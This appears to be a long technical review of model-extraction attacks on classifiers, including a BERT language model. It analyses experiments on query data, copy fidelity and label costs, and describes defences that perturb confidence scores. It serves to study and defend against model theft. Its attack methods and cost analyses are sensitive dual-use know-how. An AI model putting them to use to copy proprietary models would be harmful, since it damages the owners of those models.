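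Pictures that the attacker never sends to the target can also improve the copy. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the whole CIFAR-10 training set without labels and let it query a target with 95.75% accuracy on a few of the pictures. The attacker used MixMatch, a method that also trains on the copy's own guesses for unlabelled pictures. With 250 queries, the copy's fidelity was 88.79%, against 53.61% for a copy trained on the labelled pictures alone. With 4,000 queries, the figures were 93.99% and 87.37%. An attacker who can freely collect in-distribution pictures may therefore need very few queries, which makes limiting queries a weak defence.

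### The CIFAR-10 pictures inside CINIC-10

CINIC-10, whose column in the table is supposed to show what an attacker can do with problem-domain data, includes all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) explain in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* that they combined these with 210,000 ImageNet pictures, shrunk to the same size. They split the result equally into training, validation and test sets. Each set has 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures among its 90,000, and the test set includes the entire CIFAR-10 test set.

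Oliynyk and colleagues don't say whether they removed the CIFAR-10 pictures from CINIC-10 before the attack. If they didn't, and chose pictures at random, about 22% of the attacker's "problem-domain" pictures were original data, which may be enough to explain the result. The next table compares the fidelity of ResNet-18 copies trained on CINIC-10 with that of copies trained on about as many original pictures as the CINIC-10 sample would have contained.

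| CINIC-10 pictures | CIFAR-10 pictures expected among them | Fidelity with CINIC-10 | Fidelity with original pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,111 | 84.06% | 82.68% (1,000 pictures) |
| 20,000 | 4,444 | 89.12% | 88.94% (5,000 pictures) |
| 45,000 | 10,000 | 91.76% | 92.31% (10,000 pictures) |

In each row, the two fidelities are within 1.4 points of each other, so the CINIC-10 result is weak evidence about an attacker who has no original pictures. The small gap doesn't prove that the ImageNet pictures contributed nothing, or even that there was any overlap in the attack. If the sample included CINIC-10's test part, some copies would also have trained on the pictures used to test them.

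The problem is easy to avoid. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how classifiers perform on new kinds of data, uses only the ImageNet pictures in CINIC-10 to separate the dataset more clearly from CIFAR-10. In their later review of 47 attacks, Oliynyk and colleagues themselves tell researchers to check whether the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training and test sets. Until someone repeats the experiment without the overlap, the objects attack in *Copycat CNN* may be a better guide. Its attacker used pictures from a different source than the target's, and the copy came within 5.3 points of the target.

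### How close do the queries need to be?

Truong and colleagues tested the first premise with queries progressively less like the target's data. The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy.

| Source of queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 other classes | 93.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | at most 66.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | at most 37.2% |

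The CIFAR-100 result shows that closeness depends on more than shared classes. Truong and colleagues attribute the result largely to both CIFAR sets coming from one larger collection, Tiny Images. The pictures therefore have the same size and general look, and a photograph of some other animal can still show where the target's boundary between cat and dog lies.

They also made intermediate queries by blending each CIFAR-10 picture with a house number or a digit, pixel by pixel. The copy became less accurate as the share of CIFAR-10 in the blend fell. This is a cleaner test than comparing whole datasets, which differ in many ways at once. However, no real attacker would collect such blends.

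The first premise hardly mattered for an easy task. Truong and colleagues copied a house-number classifier to over 84% accuracy by sending it completely random inputs. They suggest that telling digits apart is simple enough for a network to learn what it needs even from noise. Queries that resemble the target's data are therefore sufficient but not always necessary, and they matter most when the task is complex.

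Truong and colleagues suspect that for complex tasks, obtaining a good set of query pictures may cost nearly as much as training a classifier from scratch. This seems plausible for rare medical scans, but less so for animals and vehicles, because pictures of them are plentiful. The main expense there is labelling the pictures, which the target classifier does for the attacker.

### What the copies miss

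In these experiments, the copies matched their targets' correct answers much more often than their targets' mistakes, a difference that overall fidelity does not show. When Oliynyk and colleagues gave each copy the same architecture as its target and 45,000 original pictures, the copies matched 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers on the test set, but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. Their published figures can also be used to count what each copy did on the pictures, out of 10,000, that its target got wrong.

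| Target | Target's mistakes | Copy made the same mistake | Copy was right | Copy made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 824 | 359 | 325 | 140 |
| ResNet-34 from scratch | 639 | 135 | 452 | 52 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-34 | 286 | 147 | 112 | 27 |

The middle row is the copy from the first section that beat its target, with 96.67% accuracy. In that row, only the copy started from pre-trained weights. In the other two rows, both models started the same way, from random weights in one row and ImageNet weights in the other. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that copies pick up more of the target's mistakes when both models start training in the same way.

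The choice of pictures may also have affected the result. The attacker's original data came from the CIFAR-10 training set, and a large network usually labels its own training pictures almost perfectly. If the target did so, the stolen labels nearly matched the true ones and contained few of the target's mistakes for the copy to learn. In-distribution pictures that the company had left out of training would give a more representative sample of the target's behaviour.

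The copies trained on CINIC-10 offer a partial check, because the target should make more mistakes on unfamiliar pictures. With the same architecture and the same target (93.61% accurate), the CINIC-10 copy reproduced 270 of the target's 639 mistakes, twice as many as the copy trained on the original pictures. But it was also a weaker classifier, and got only 259 of the 639 pictures right. When either copy got one of these pictures wrong, it gave the same wrong answer as the target about 71% or 72% of the time. This suggests that mostly the same pictures were hard for the target and both copies, and that the CINIC-10 copy simply got more of them wrong.

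High accuracy is therefore poor evidence of copying. The target, with 97.14% accuracy, was a ResNet-34 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with true labels, so a developer could build a ResNet-34 with about 96.67% accuracy from the same pictures without copying. Fidelity also needs careful interpretation, because any two classifiers with accuracies of 97.14% and 96.49% must agree on at least 93.63% of the test pictures, even if neither is a copy of the other. The copy with 96.49% accuracy agreed with its target on 96.84%.

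Since copies learn correct answers much better than mistakes, a more accurate target is easier to copy faithfully. Oliynyk and colleagues go further and describe the target's accuracy as a factor that limits fidelity. Their results support a strong tendency but not a strict limit, because a ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet agreed with it on 91.95% of pictures, slightly more than SimpleNet's own accuracy of 91.76%.

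### Randomness in training

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from chance. Training starts from random weights, at least in the new output layer, and goes through the pictures in random order. The graphics card can also introduce small differences, because it may sum numbers in a different order each time.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used a target classifier to label a set of pictures, trained ten copies on those labels, and compared the copies with one another. The classifiers were about 90% accurate.

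| Inputs | Copies agreed, all randomness left free | Copies agreed, starting weights and order fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Pictures altered to fool the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random pixels | 60.2% | 65.7% |

If two copies trained on identical answers disagree on a picture, those answers didn't determine how a copy would classify it. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity in this experiment. Strictly, agreement between copies implies a looser limit. Whenever two copies disagree, at least one of them disagrees with the target, but the other may agree with it. If they disagree on 6.6% of pictures, their average disagreement with the target is at least 3.3%, so their average fidelity could be as high as 96.7%. Both limits apply only to this dataset and training method.

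Copies agreed most readily on typical examples of a class, such as an ordinary shirt. Oliynyk and colleagues also found that randomness most affects the copy's behaviour on inputs the target gets wrong. These losses of agreement matter little to a thief, but they matter more to an attacker who wants to fool the target.

Such an attacker might look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. Oliynyk and colleagues made some that fooled their copies, and at most 16% of these also fooled the targets. They think the alterations may have been too small to carry over, and stronger ones would probably work more often. Still, the result suggests that two models can agree on nearly all ordinary photographs but have different boundaries between classes.

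Even on ordinary photographs, agreement can be much lower when there are more classes. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper about a defence, reports that copies of undefended targets agreed with them on 83% of pictures for CIFAR-10 and only 49% for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has 600 pictures per class and CIFAR-10 has 6,000, so an attacker with the same number of pictures has a tenth as many of each class. The 83% is also well below the agreement Oliynyk and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10. To make a close copy, an attacker therefore needs enough examples of each class and a good way of training on them, as well as in-distribution data.

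## What does the attacker gain from the classifier beyond labels?

An attacker who has in-distribution pictures could pay people to label them. Stealing labels is worthwhile only if the target classifier's answers are better or cheaper than bought labels. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues argue that the answers are usually no better, that such an attacker gets little from the target except labelling, and that the target isn't always the cheapest labeller. They conclude that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat of model extraction, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's.

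### Three sources of labels

Their attacker has a random subset of the target's own training set, without labels. They trained copies on this data using either the true labels, the target's top labels, or its full confidence scores. If the target's outputs provided more information than the true labels, the copies trained on those outputs should have outperformed the one trained on true labels.

They ran the main comparison on two tasks. For CIFAR-10, the target was a network that Truong and colleagues had published. For text, it was BERT, a pre-trained language network, fine-tuned on MNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the accuracies of copies trained on scores:

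| Share of the training set | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Target (trained on all of it) | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Copies trained on the target's top labels did about as well as copies trained on the true labels. Shafran and colleagues found much the same with classifiers for 67 kinds of indoor scene, 200 species of bird and 256 kinds of object. The target's answers didn't make training faster either, except that scores helped somewhat when the attacker had only 5% of the data.

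The 79.21% is low for 5,000 pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues got about 89% by fine-tuning a pre-trained ResNet-18 on that many stolen top labels. However, someone who buys labels can fine-tune the same public network, so pre-training gives the attacker no advantage over a buyer.

### A problem with the comparison

The attacker's data came from the target's training set, which a large network usually labels almost perfectly. The stolen top labels were therefore probably nearly identical to the true labels, and copies trained on either would perform similarly regardless of what the target had learned.

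The scores probably added little for the same reason. Training on scores can show a copy which pictures are ambiguous, but only if the target gives those pictures less confident scores. Suppose the target gives a training photograph of a dog a score of 0.999 for "dog", and the half-trained copy gives it 0.60. By the gradients worked out earlier, training on scores raises the dog logit in proportion to 0.399, and training on the top label raises it in proportion to 0.400. If the target gives an unfamiliar, blurry photograph 0.70 and the copy again gives 0.60, the values are 0.10 and 0.40.

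A fairer test would use in-distribution pictures that the company had left out of training. The target would mislabel about 4.5% of them, which would make the stolen labels less accurate, but its scores would be more informative. Shafran and colleagues suggest that such pictures could serve an attacker equally well, but they made the comparison on training pictures.

The Copycat experiments did use pictures from outside the target's training set, and networks trained on stolen labels beat networks trained on the same pictures' true labels in all three tasks, by 0.9 to 7.9 points. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that the target only supplies labels, and the experiments of Shafran and colleagues don't account for it. One possible explanation is that the Copycat attacker asked for a new label for every altered version of a photograph, while the true-label network reused the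 original's label. Another is that the pictures came from a different collection than the target's, and the people who labelled them may have followed different rules. Two groups of annotators could easily disagree about whether a face shows fear or surprise. If the target's training labels followed the same rules as the test set's, its labels would suit the test better than the true ones do.

### What scores and unfamiliar queries add

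Oliynyk and colleagues report that every paper in their review that compared scores with top labels found that attacks worked better with scores. Much of the apparent conflict with Shafran and colleagues disappears when the attacks are sorted by the attacker's data. All the attacks in this table targeted CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first three rows are from the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, and the last three are from Shafran and colleagues.

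| Attacker's queries | Copy trained on top labels | Copy trained on scores | Gain from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 53.6% | 88.2% | 34.6 points |
| 20 million generated inputs | 78.72% | 91.34% | 12.6 points |
| 8 million generated inputs | 84.51% | 91.24% | 6.7 points |
| 500 training pictures, 49,500 of random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% | 20.8 points |
| 500 training pictures, 49,500 house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% | 7.2 points |
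| 5,000 training pictures, 45,000 of random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% | 1.3 points |

The targets and training methods differ between attacks, so only the gain within each row is a fair comparison. Scores helped most when the attacker had few or no relevant pictures. This makes sense because a house number, for example, belongs to none of the ten classes, so a label such as "truck" is close to arbitrary, while the ten scores show which features the target was responding to. For a clear photograph of a dog, the label "dog" already gives nearly all the information in the scores.

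There is also weak evidence that top labels are enough for an attacker with original data. In the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, one attack used scores for 10,000 original pictures and produced a copy with 92.50% accuracy. Their own attack used only top labels for the same number of pictures, and its copy reached 93.05%. The two targets had nearly the same accuracy, but the attacks chose their queries and trained their copies differently.

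Scores on familiar data may help an attacker more than these results suggest. In the distillation experiment in the first section, softened scores helped a small network roughly halve its errors on handwritten digits. Softening enlarges the scores of the wrong classes, which are close to zero when the top score is 0.999. An attacker can use it only if the interface returns enough decimal places. Shafran and colleagues don't report trying softening.

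An attacker can always discard the scores and train on the top labels alone. The resulting accuracy is the labels-only baseline, and a defence that changes the scores but not the top label cannot push the attacker below it. For an attacker with plenty of in-distribution data, training on labels alone seems to work nearly as well as the full attack.

The target can also answer queries that no human could label sensibly. Whether it classifies random noise as a frog or a ship still reveals something about how it divides up its inputs. Shafran and colleagues gave their attackers enough of these extra queries to reach a total of 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. (Their attack with generated inputs had 20 million.) An attacker with 1% of the training data gained up to 50 percentage points of accuracy. With 10%, even noise raised accuracy from 79.21% to 82.56%. With 50%, no kind of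 extra query added more than 1.4 points. The gains also depend on the target returning its true outputs for unfamiliar queries, and they shrank when the researchers made it return false ones.

### What a label costs

If stolen and bought labels are equally useful, the choice between them comes down to price. Suppose the attacker has $n$ pictures, each costing $c$ to collect. A bought label costs $b$ and a query costs $q$. Buying costs $n(c+b)$ in total and stealing costs $n(c+q)$, so stealing saves

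$$n(c+b) - n(c+q) = n(b-q).$$

The pictures and the training cost the same on both routes, because each route trains the same network on the same number of pictures.

Shafran and colleagues instead compare the thief's costs with those of the company, which had all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures labelled at about 4 cents each. Spreading that $2,400 over the thief's 3,000 queries gives the break-even price of 80 cents per query mentioned in the first section. But someone with those 3,000 pictures could have them labelled for $120. If the labels are equally good, stealing is worthwhile only when a query costs less than 4 cents. This correction supports their view that stealing often saves little.

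AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* currently lists $0.001 per picture for the first million pictures a month. Crowd labels cost more. According to AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, a customer can pay a worker on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, from $0.012 to $1.20 to classify an image, with higher pay for longer tasks. *Amazon Augmented AI*, AWS's page on its human-review service, recommends several reviewers per object for better accuracy, and the customer pays for each one separately. Three workers at the lowest rate would cost $0.036, close to the $0.04 that Shafran and colleagues used.

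They expect medical labels to cost more but give no price. The last row below assumes, for illustration, a specialist who charges $120 an hour and labels one image a minute. The crowd prices are payments to workers and exclude any fee to Amazon.

| Source of labels | Per picture | 5,000 pictures | 45,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query to a commercial classifier | $0.001 | $5 | $45 |
| One crowd worker, lowest rate | $0.012 | $60 | $540 |
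| Three crowd workers, lowest rate | $0.036 | $180 | $1,620 |
| One crowd worker, highest rate | $1.20 | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| Specialist (assumed rate) | $2.00 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

For photographs of animals and vehicles, an attacker with 5,000 pictures saves about $175 by querying the classifier instead of hiring three workers to label each one, and an attacker with 45,000 pictures saves about $1,575. The queries might be free, because AWS offers new customers up to $200 in credits that they can spend on Rekognition, enough for 200,000 pictures. If the company made copying impossible, the attacker would spend less than $2,000 extra, because they could buy the labels and train the same network.

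When only experts can label the data, however, the attacker saves nearly $10,000 on 5,000 images at the assumed rate, and a real medical service would have to charge far more than a tenth of a cent per query to change that. Shafran and colleagues accept this exception, saying that some uses, including those with medical data, may have no cheaper source of labels. Their experiments don't test this, because they measure how useful the labels are and not what they cost. A company whose main expense was labeling therefore still has reason to worry about copying, even if the target provides only labels.

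Raising the query price would reduce the attacker's saving. But if the company charged as much as a human label costs, it would lose honest customers who came to avoid that cost, though some would stay for the speed. Regular customers would also pay the higher price for longer, because the attacker stops paying once it has collected its labels.

Methods that learn from few labels also make the saving smaller. With MixMatch, described in the previous section, Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 stolen labels. At the prices above, those labels would cost 25 cents from the classifier, $9 from crowd workers and $500 from the specialist. MixMatch makes stealing cheaper, but it works just as well with labels bought elsewhere, so it also gives the attacker less reason to steal.

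### When the target has seen far more data

A commercial classifier may have learned from data that no attacker could collect. Its answers might pass on some of that knowledge, which a crowd worker's labels could not. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, the target was trained on ten times as much data as the attacker with a 10% share had, yet the copy was no better than one trained on true labels. But their use of training pictures weakens this evidence too.

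Jagielski and colleagues tested the idea with a much larger difference. Their target had 193 million weights and was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker trained networks of two sizes on either all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures or a random tenth of them, using either the target's scores or ImageNet's own labels. The table shows top-five accuracy, which is how often the true class was among a network's five highest scores. The target's was 97.2%.

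| Copy and pictures | ImageNet's labels | Target's scores | Target's top five scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50, 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 82.97% |
| ResNet-v2-200, 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 85.00% |
| ResNet-v2-50, 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | 93.12% |
| ResNet-v2-200, 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | 94.21% |

Copies trained on the target's answers beat those trained on human labels every time, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. When the researchers also trained the network to predict how far each unlabelled picture had been rotated, the best copy's top label was right 64.5% of the time, against 62.5% with ImageNet's labels. So the target provided something beyond ordinary labels, which counts against the strongest form of Shafran and colleagues' claim.

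Even in the best case, full scores closed only about a sixth of the gap between the network trained on human labels and the target. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the copies' designs rather than missing data. Returning five scores instead of a thousand made almost no difference to the attacker, so a company would gain little by hiding the rest.

Jagielski and colleagues call these improvements significant for a task with 1,000 classes, and note that the best published accuracy on ImageNet had been rising by about one point a year. That comparison overstates the gain, because it is much easier to add a point to a modest network trained on a tenth of the data than to the best published accuracy. An attacker who could collect more images would do far better, since going from 10% to 100% of ImageNet added about ten points with either kind of label.

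### When the attacker wants the target's mistakes

Someone preparing another attack has a reason to query the target instead of buying labels, because they want a copy that behaves like it. Jagielski and colleagues give three examples. Adversarial examples made on a copy are more likely to fool the target if the two models behave alike. Membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in the training data, benefits from a copy that reproduces the target's confidence. With an exact functional copy, an attacker could check whether the network had learned attributes that its owner didn't intend it to.

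Shafran and colleagues measured only accuracy and excluded high-fidelity attacks, so they don't answer this objection. A high-fidelity attacker wants to copy the target's predictions, including its mistakes, so the true label is wrong for that purpose whenever the target misclassifies an input.

But fine-tuning on the target's answers may give this attacker little beyond accuracy. In the ImageNet experiment, networks trained only on ImageNet's labels, without the target's answers, had a top-five fidelity to the target of 82.95% to 95.11%. Training on the target's scores raised this by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. Most of the agreement came from both models doing the same task well. Copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers reproduced at most about half of their targets' mistakes, even with 45,000 original pictures. An attacker who needs those mistakes has to get them from the target, but will probably need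 a better method than training on its answers to ordinary pictures.

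## How can a defender alter confidence scores without changing the answer?

A company can hide its confidence scores and return only top labels, but honest customers then lose the scores too. Since 2017, researchers have looked for ways to alter the scores instead. The interface still returns a score for every class, and the same class still scores highest, but a copy trained on the altered scores performs worse.

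### The defender's problem

Let $p$ be the scores that the target computes for a photograph, and $q$ the scores that the company returns. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, write the defender's task as a constrained optimisation. In simplified form, it is

$$\max_q \ \text{harm}(q,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |q_k-p_k| \le \varepsilon, \quad \arg\max_k q_k = \arg\max_k p_k, \quad q_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k q_k = 1.$$

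The first constraint limits the distortion, measured by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the scores and ranges from 0 to 2. The second keeps the top label the same, and the last two ensure that the returned scores are valid probabilities. The defender can't see the attacker's copy, so they have to estimate the "harm". The methods below differ mainly in how they do this, and some also drop one of the constraints.

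Suppose a classifier scores a photograph as dog 0.70, cat 0.20 and horse 0.10, and the company returns 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 instead. The top label is still "dog", and the distortion, which is the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.60.

Suppose the attacker's half-trained copy scores the same photograph 0.50 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.20 for horse. The gradient formula from the section on fine-tuning shows that the true scores would raise the dog logit in proportion to 0.20 and lower the other two in proportion to 0.10 each. The altered scores instead lower the dog logit in proportion to 0.05 and the cat logit in proportion to 0.15, and raise the horse logit in proportion to 0.20. The two updates are about 104 degrees apart, so this training step hurts the copy slightly more than it helps.

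However, a copy that learned the altered scores perfectly would still answer "dog". The defence works only because copies don't fit their training data perfectly and have to generalise to new pictures. Altering the scores cuts the lead of "dog" from 0.50 to 0.05, so a small error that wouldn't have mattered before can now change the copy's answer.

Customers who want only the label are unaffected. But a customer who sends every photograph with a top score below 0.60 to a human reviewer would now pay for a review of this one.

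*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) calls a defence accuracy-preserving if it never changes the top label. An accuracy-constrained defence may change some labels, as long as accuracy stays above a set floor. The paper's own defence is accuracy-constrained, and gives misleading outputs only for queries that look unfamiliar. Many of the best-known results come from accuracy-constrained defences, so it matters which kind of defence a result is for.

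### Returning less detail

The simplest defence is to return 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. If the top score was $p_{\text{top}}$, the distortion is $2(1-p_{\text{top}})$. This is 0.60 for the photograph above, the same as for the altered scores. It is close to zero for a confident prediction and close to 1.8 for ten nearly equal scores.

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reported that hiding the confidence scores lowered the accuracy of an attacker's copy by only 0.2 points for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but by up to 23.4 points for a classifier of 200 bird species. The attacker used pictures unrelated to the target's task, so an attacker with in-distribution pictures would probably lose less accuracy.

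Honest customers can no longer do anything that depends on the target's confidence, such as using low top scores to spot pictures the classifier wasn't built for. Tang and colleagues measured how well top scores identify such pictures by the chance that a familiar picture gets a higher top score than an unfamiliar one. When every top score is 1, the result is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth add in *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) that hiding scores makes a model harder for outsiders to examine.

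Rounding is milder. Rounding to one decimal place changes [0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31] to [0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3], a distortion of 0.08. It can also create ties for first place, as it does here for the third class. It leaves [0.70, 0.20, 0.10] unchanged, and it usually removes too little information to protect much. Tang and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy from 87.32% to 86.91%.

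### The reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a fixed formula that makes scores misleading as well as less informative. It uses the sigmoid function $s(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and its inverse:

$$q_k = \alpha\left(p_k - \beta\left[s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(p_k)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]\right)$$

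The term in square brackets is positive for scores above one half and negative for scores below it, so the formula lowers high scores and raises low ones. The company chooses $\beta$, which sets the size of the change, and $\gamma$, which sets its shape. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the results to sum to one.

With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the formula has these effects on two photographs of dogs:

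| Photograph | True scores | Returned scores | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Clear | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.62, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.76 |

The target was almost certain about one photograph and unsure about the other, but the returned scores are nearly the same. This makes the scores less useful to customers as well as attackers. The formula is also hard to reverse because two different true scores can produce the same result. It can also change the order of low scores. Before rescaling, it turns 0.001 into 0.24 and 0.10 into 0.19.

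Lee and colleagues ran one of the few tests with in-distribution data, giving their attacker pictures held back from the target's training set. They reported that after 19,200 queries to a defended CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy agreed with the target on 40% of test pictures, compared with 82% without the defence. The target was weak, with an accuracy of 75%. The defence lowered that by only two points but changed the top label on 15% of pictures, so it was not strictly accuracy-preserving in this test. On the other five datasets, it changed at most 1% of labels.

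The distortion was very large. For handwritten digits, scores changed by an average of 0.17 per class, or 1.7 in total over ten classes, close to the maximum of 2. Lee and colleagues argue that this wouldn't affect decisions in many applications, because the scores change most when the target is confident. That is true for customers who only read the label, but not for those who need to know which answers to trust.

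### Aiming at the attacker's gradients

The reverse sigmoid treats a score of 0.2 the same way for every photograph. Other methods calculate which change to the scores would most damage the training of the attacker's copy for each query. To do this, they need a stand-in for that copy, usually called a surrogate.

Kilcher and Hofmann (2017), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, used the target itself as the surrogate, reasoning that the attacker is trying to build something like it. Their aim was to make the training gradients as large as possible, because training settles down only when gradients become small:

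$$q = p + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_p \lVert\nabla_\theta\, c(F_\theta,x,p)\rVert_2\big)$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the target with weights $\theta$, $x$ is the query and $c$ is the training loss. The formula raises a score by $\varepsilon$ if this makes the gradient longer, and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ otherwise. The $\varepsilon$ here limits the change to each score, not the total change. With $\varepsilon = 0.003$, the photograph's scores might become [0.697, 0.203, 0.103]. These add up to 1.003, so the company still has to normalise them.

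Kilcher and Hofmann reported that a tiny change to a digit classifier's confidence scores reduced the accuracy of copies to little better than random guessing, while the top label stayed the same on more than 99.9% of outputs. The attacker started with 150 labelled pictures and generated more by altering them.

The size of the effect is hard to explain. A copy that learned the altered scores would be within about 0.003 of the target on every class, so the damage must come from the training process. Perhaps the formula sometimes made a small score negative. The cross-entropy would then have no minimum, because the copy could keep lowering its loss by pushing its own score for that class towards zero. But Kilcher and Hofmann say the defence also worked with a normalisation that removes negative scores, so this can't be the whole explanation.

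*Prediction Poisoning* changes the direction of the gradient instead of its length. When the attacker trains on scores $q$, the update to the copy's weights $w$ is proportional to

$$a(q) = \sum_k q_k \nabla_w \log g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the copy's score for class $k$. The defence looks for the $q$ that makes the angle between $a(q)$ and the correct update $a(p)$ as large as possible. Orekondy and colleagues estimated these gradients with a surrogate, and found that an untrained network with random weights worked best.

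The defender searches for good altered scores in two steps. The first is to try putting all the probability on each class in turn and keep the choice that gives the largest angle. The second is to move the true scores towards that choice until they reach the distortion limit. If the choice for the photograph is "horse" and the limit is 0.60, the scores move a third of the way to [0, 0, 1] and become [0.47, 0.13, 0.40]. With a limit of 0.90, they move halfway and become [0.35, 0.10, 0.55], which changes the top label to "horse".

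The main version allows the top label to change. A second version, MAD-argmax, considers only scores that keep the top label. For example, it could move the scores towards [0.5, 0, 0.5], which gives [0.55, 0.05, 0.40] at a distortion of 0.60.

Orekondy and colleagues reported that the main version lowered the accuracy of a copied digit classifier from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the target's own accuracy fell by less than one point. For the bird classifier, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target's fell by two points. They also reported that MAD-argmax lowered the copy's accuracy by at least 20% on all six datasets without changing any labels.

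This required a large distortion of the scores customers receive. To push the accuracy of the copied digit classifier below 80%, the main version had to change the scores by an L1 distance of 0.95, though the reverse sigmoid needed even more, about 1.5. The method is also slow, since it computes a separate gradient for every class on every query.

### Gradient redirection

Mazeika and colleagues made the calculation much faster by changing the goal. Instead of the largest angle, they look for the scores that push the copy's weights furthest in a chosen direction $z$:

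$$\max_q \ \langle a(q), z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |q_k-p_k| \le \varepsilon, \quad q_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k q_k = 1$$

The objective to maximise is a weighted sum of the returned scores, with a fixed weight for each class, so this is a linear programme. A simple procedure solves it by adding $\varepsilon/2$ to the score of the class with the largest weight and subtracting the same total from the classes with the smallest weights, starting with the lowest and reducing each score to zero before moving on to the next.

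Suppose "horse" is the most valuable class for the photograph, "cat" is the least valuable, and the limit is 0.60. "Horse" gains 0.30, "cat" loses all of its 0.20, and "dog" loses the remaining 0.10, which gives [0.60, 0, 0.40]. If "dog" were the least valuable instead, the result would be [0.40, 0.20, 0.40], with "dog" and "horse" tied. The formula does not guarantee that the top label stays the same, so this is an accuracy-constrained defence.

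The defender can compute the values of all the classes together with roughly three extra passes through the surrogate, however many classes there are. Mazeika and colleagues' full defence, GRAD², uses the same direction for every query, so that the changes add up over many pictures instead of cancelling out. They also train the surrogate on the attacker's queries. A real defender who couldn't tell which queries came from the attacker would have to use a mixture of everyone's.

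They tested two kinds of attacker. A knowledge-limited attacker has pictures of other things, such as CIFAR-100 pictures for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier. A distribution-aware attacker has ImageNet pictures chosen because they show the target's classes, which this report would call problem-domain data. At a cost of one point of the target's accuracy, Mazeika and colleagues reported these results:

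| Target | Distribution-aware: no defence | Distribution-aware: GRAD² | Knowledge-limited: no defence | Knowledge-limited: GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 83.6% | 89.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 56.6% | 55.5% | 44.8% |
| Birds | 59.7% | 45.9% | 58.7% | 42.1% |

The defence did little when the scores had to stay close to their original values. With an average distortion of 0.1, the distribution-aware copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 90.5%, half a percentage point less than with no defence. With a distortion of 0.5, it reached 84.5%.

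### The noise transition matrix

In 2024, Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, replaced the calculation for each query with a single matrix that the defender learns in advance. The company multiplies every set of scores by this matrix $T$:

$$q_k = \sum_j p_j T_{jk}$$

The entry $T_{jk}$ is the share of class $j$'s probability that moves to class $k$, so each row sums to one. Take this matrix as an example:

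| From | To dog | To cat | To horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Cat | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Horse | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

It turns [0.70, 0.20, 0.10] into [0.44, 0.21, 0.35], with a distortion of 0.52 and the same top label.

Researchers already used such matrices to describe datasets in which some labels are wrong. The connection follows from the attacker's loss, which can be rearranged as

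$$-\sum_k q_k \log g_k = \sum_j p_j \sum_k T_{jk}\,(-\log g_k).$$

The right-hand side is the average loss of an attacker who draws a label at random from the true scores and then changes it at random according to the matrix. If the target gives a photograph a score of 100% for "dog", training on the altered scores is like training on many copies of the photograph, with 50% labeled "dog", 10% "cat" and 40% "horse". Wu and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the attacker learns from noisy labels, with a different weight for each example.

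The comparison is limited because someone with a noisy dataset sees only one random label per picture and may memorise the wrong ones. This attacker sees the average of such labels, in which "dog" still has the highest score.

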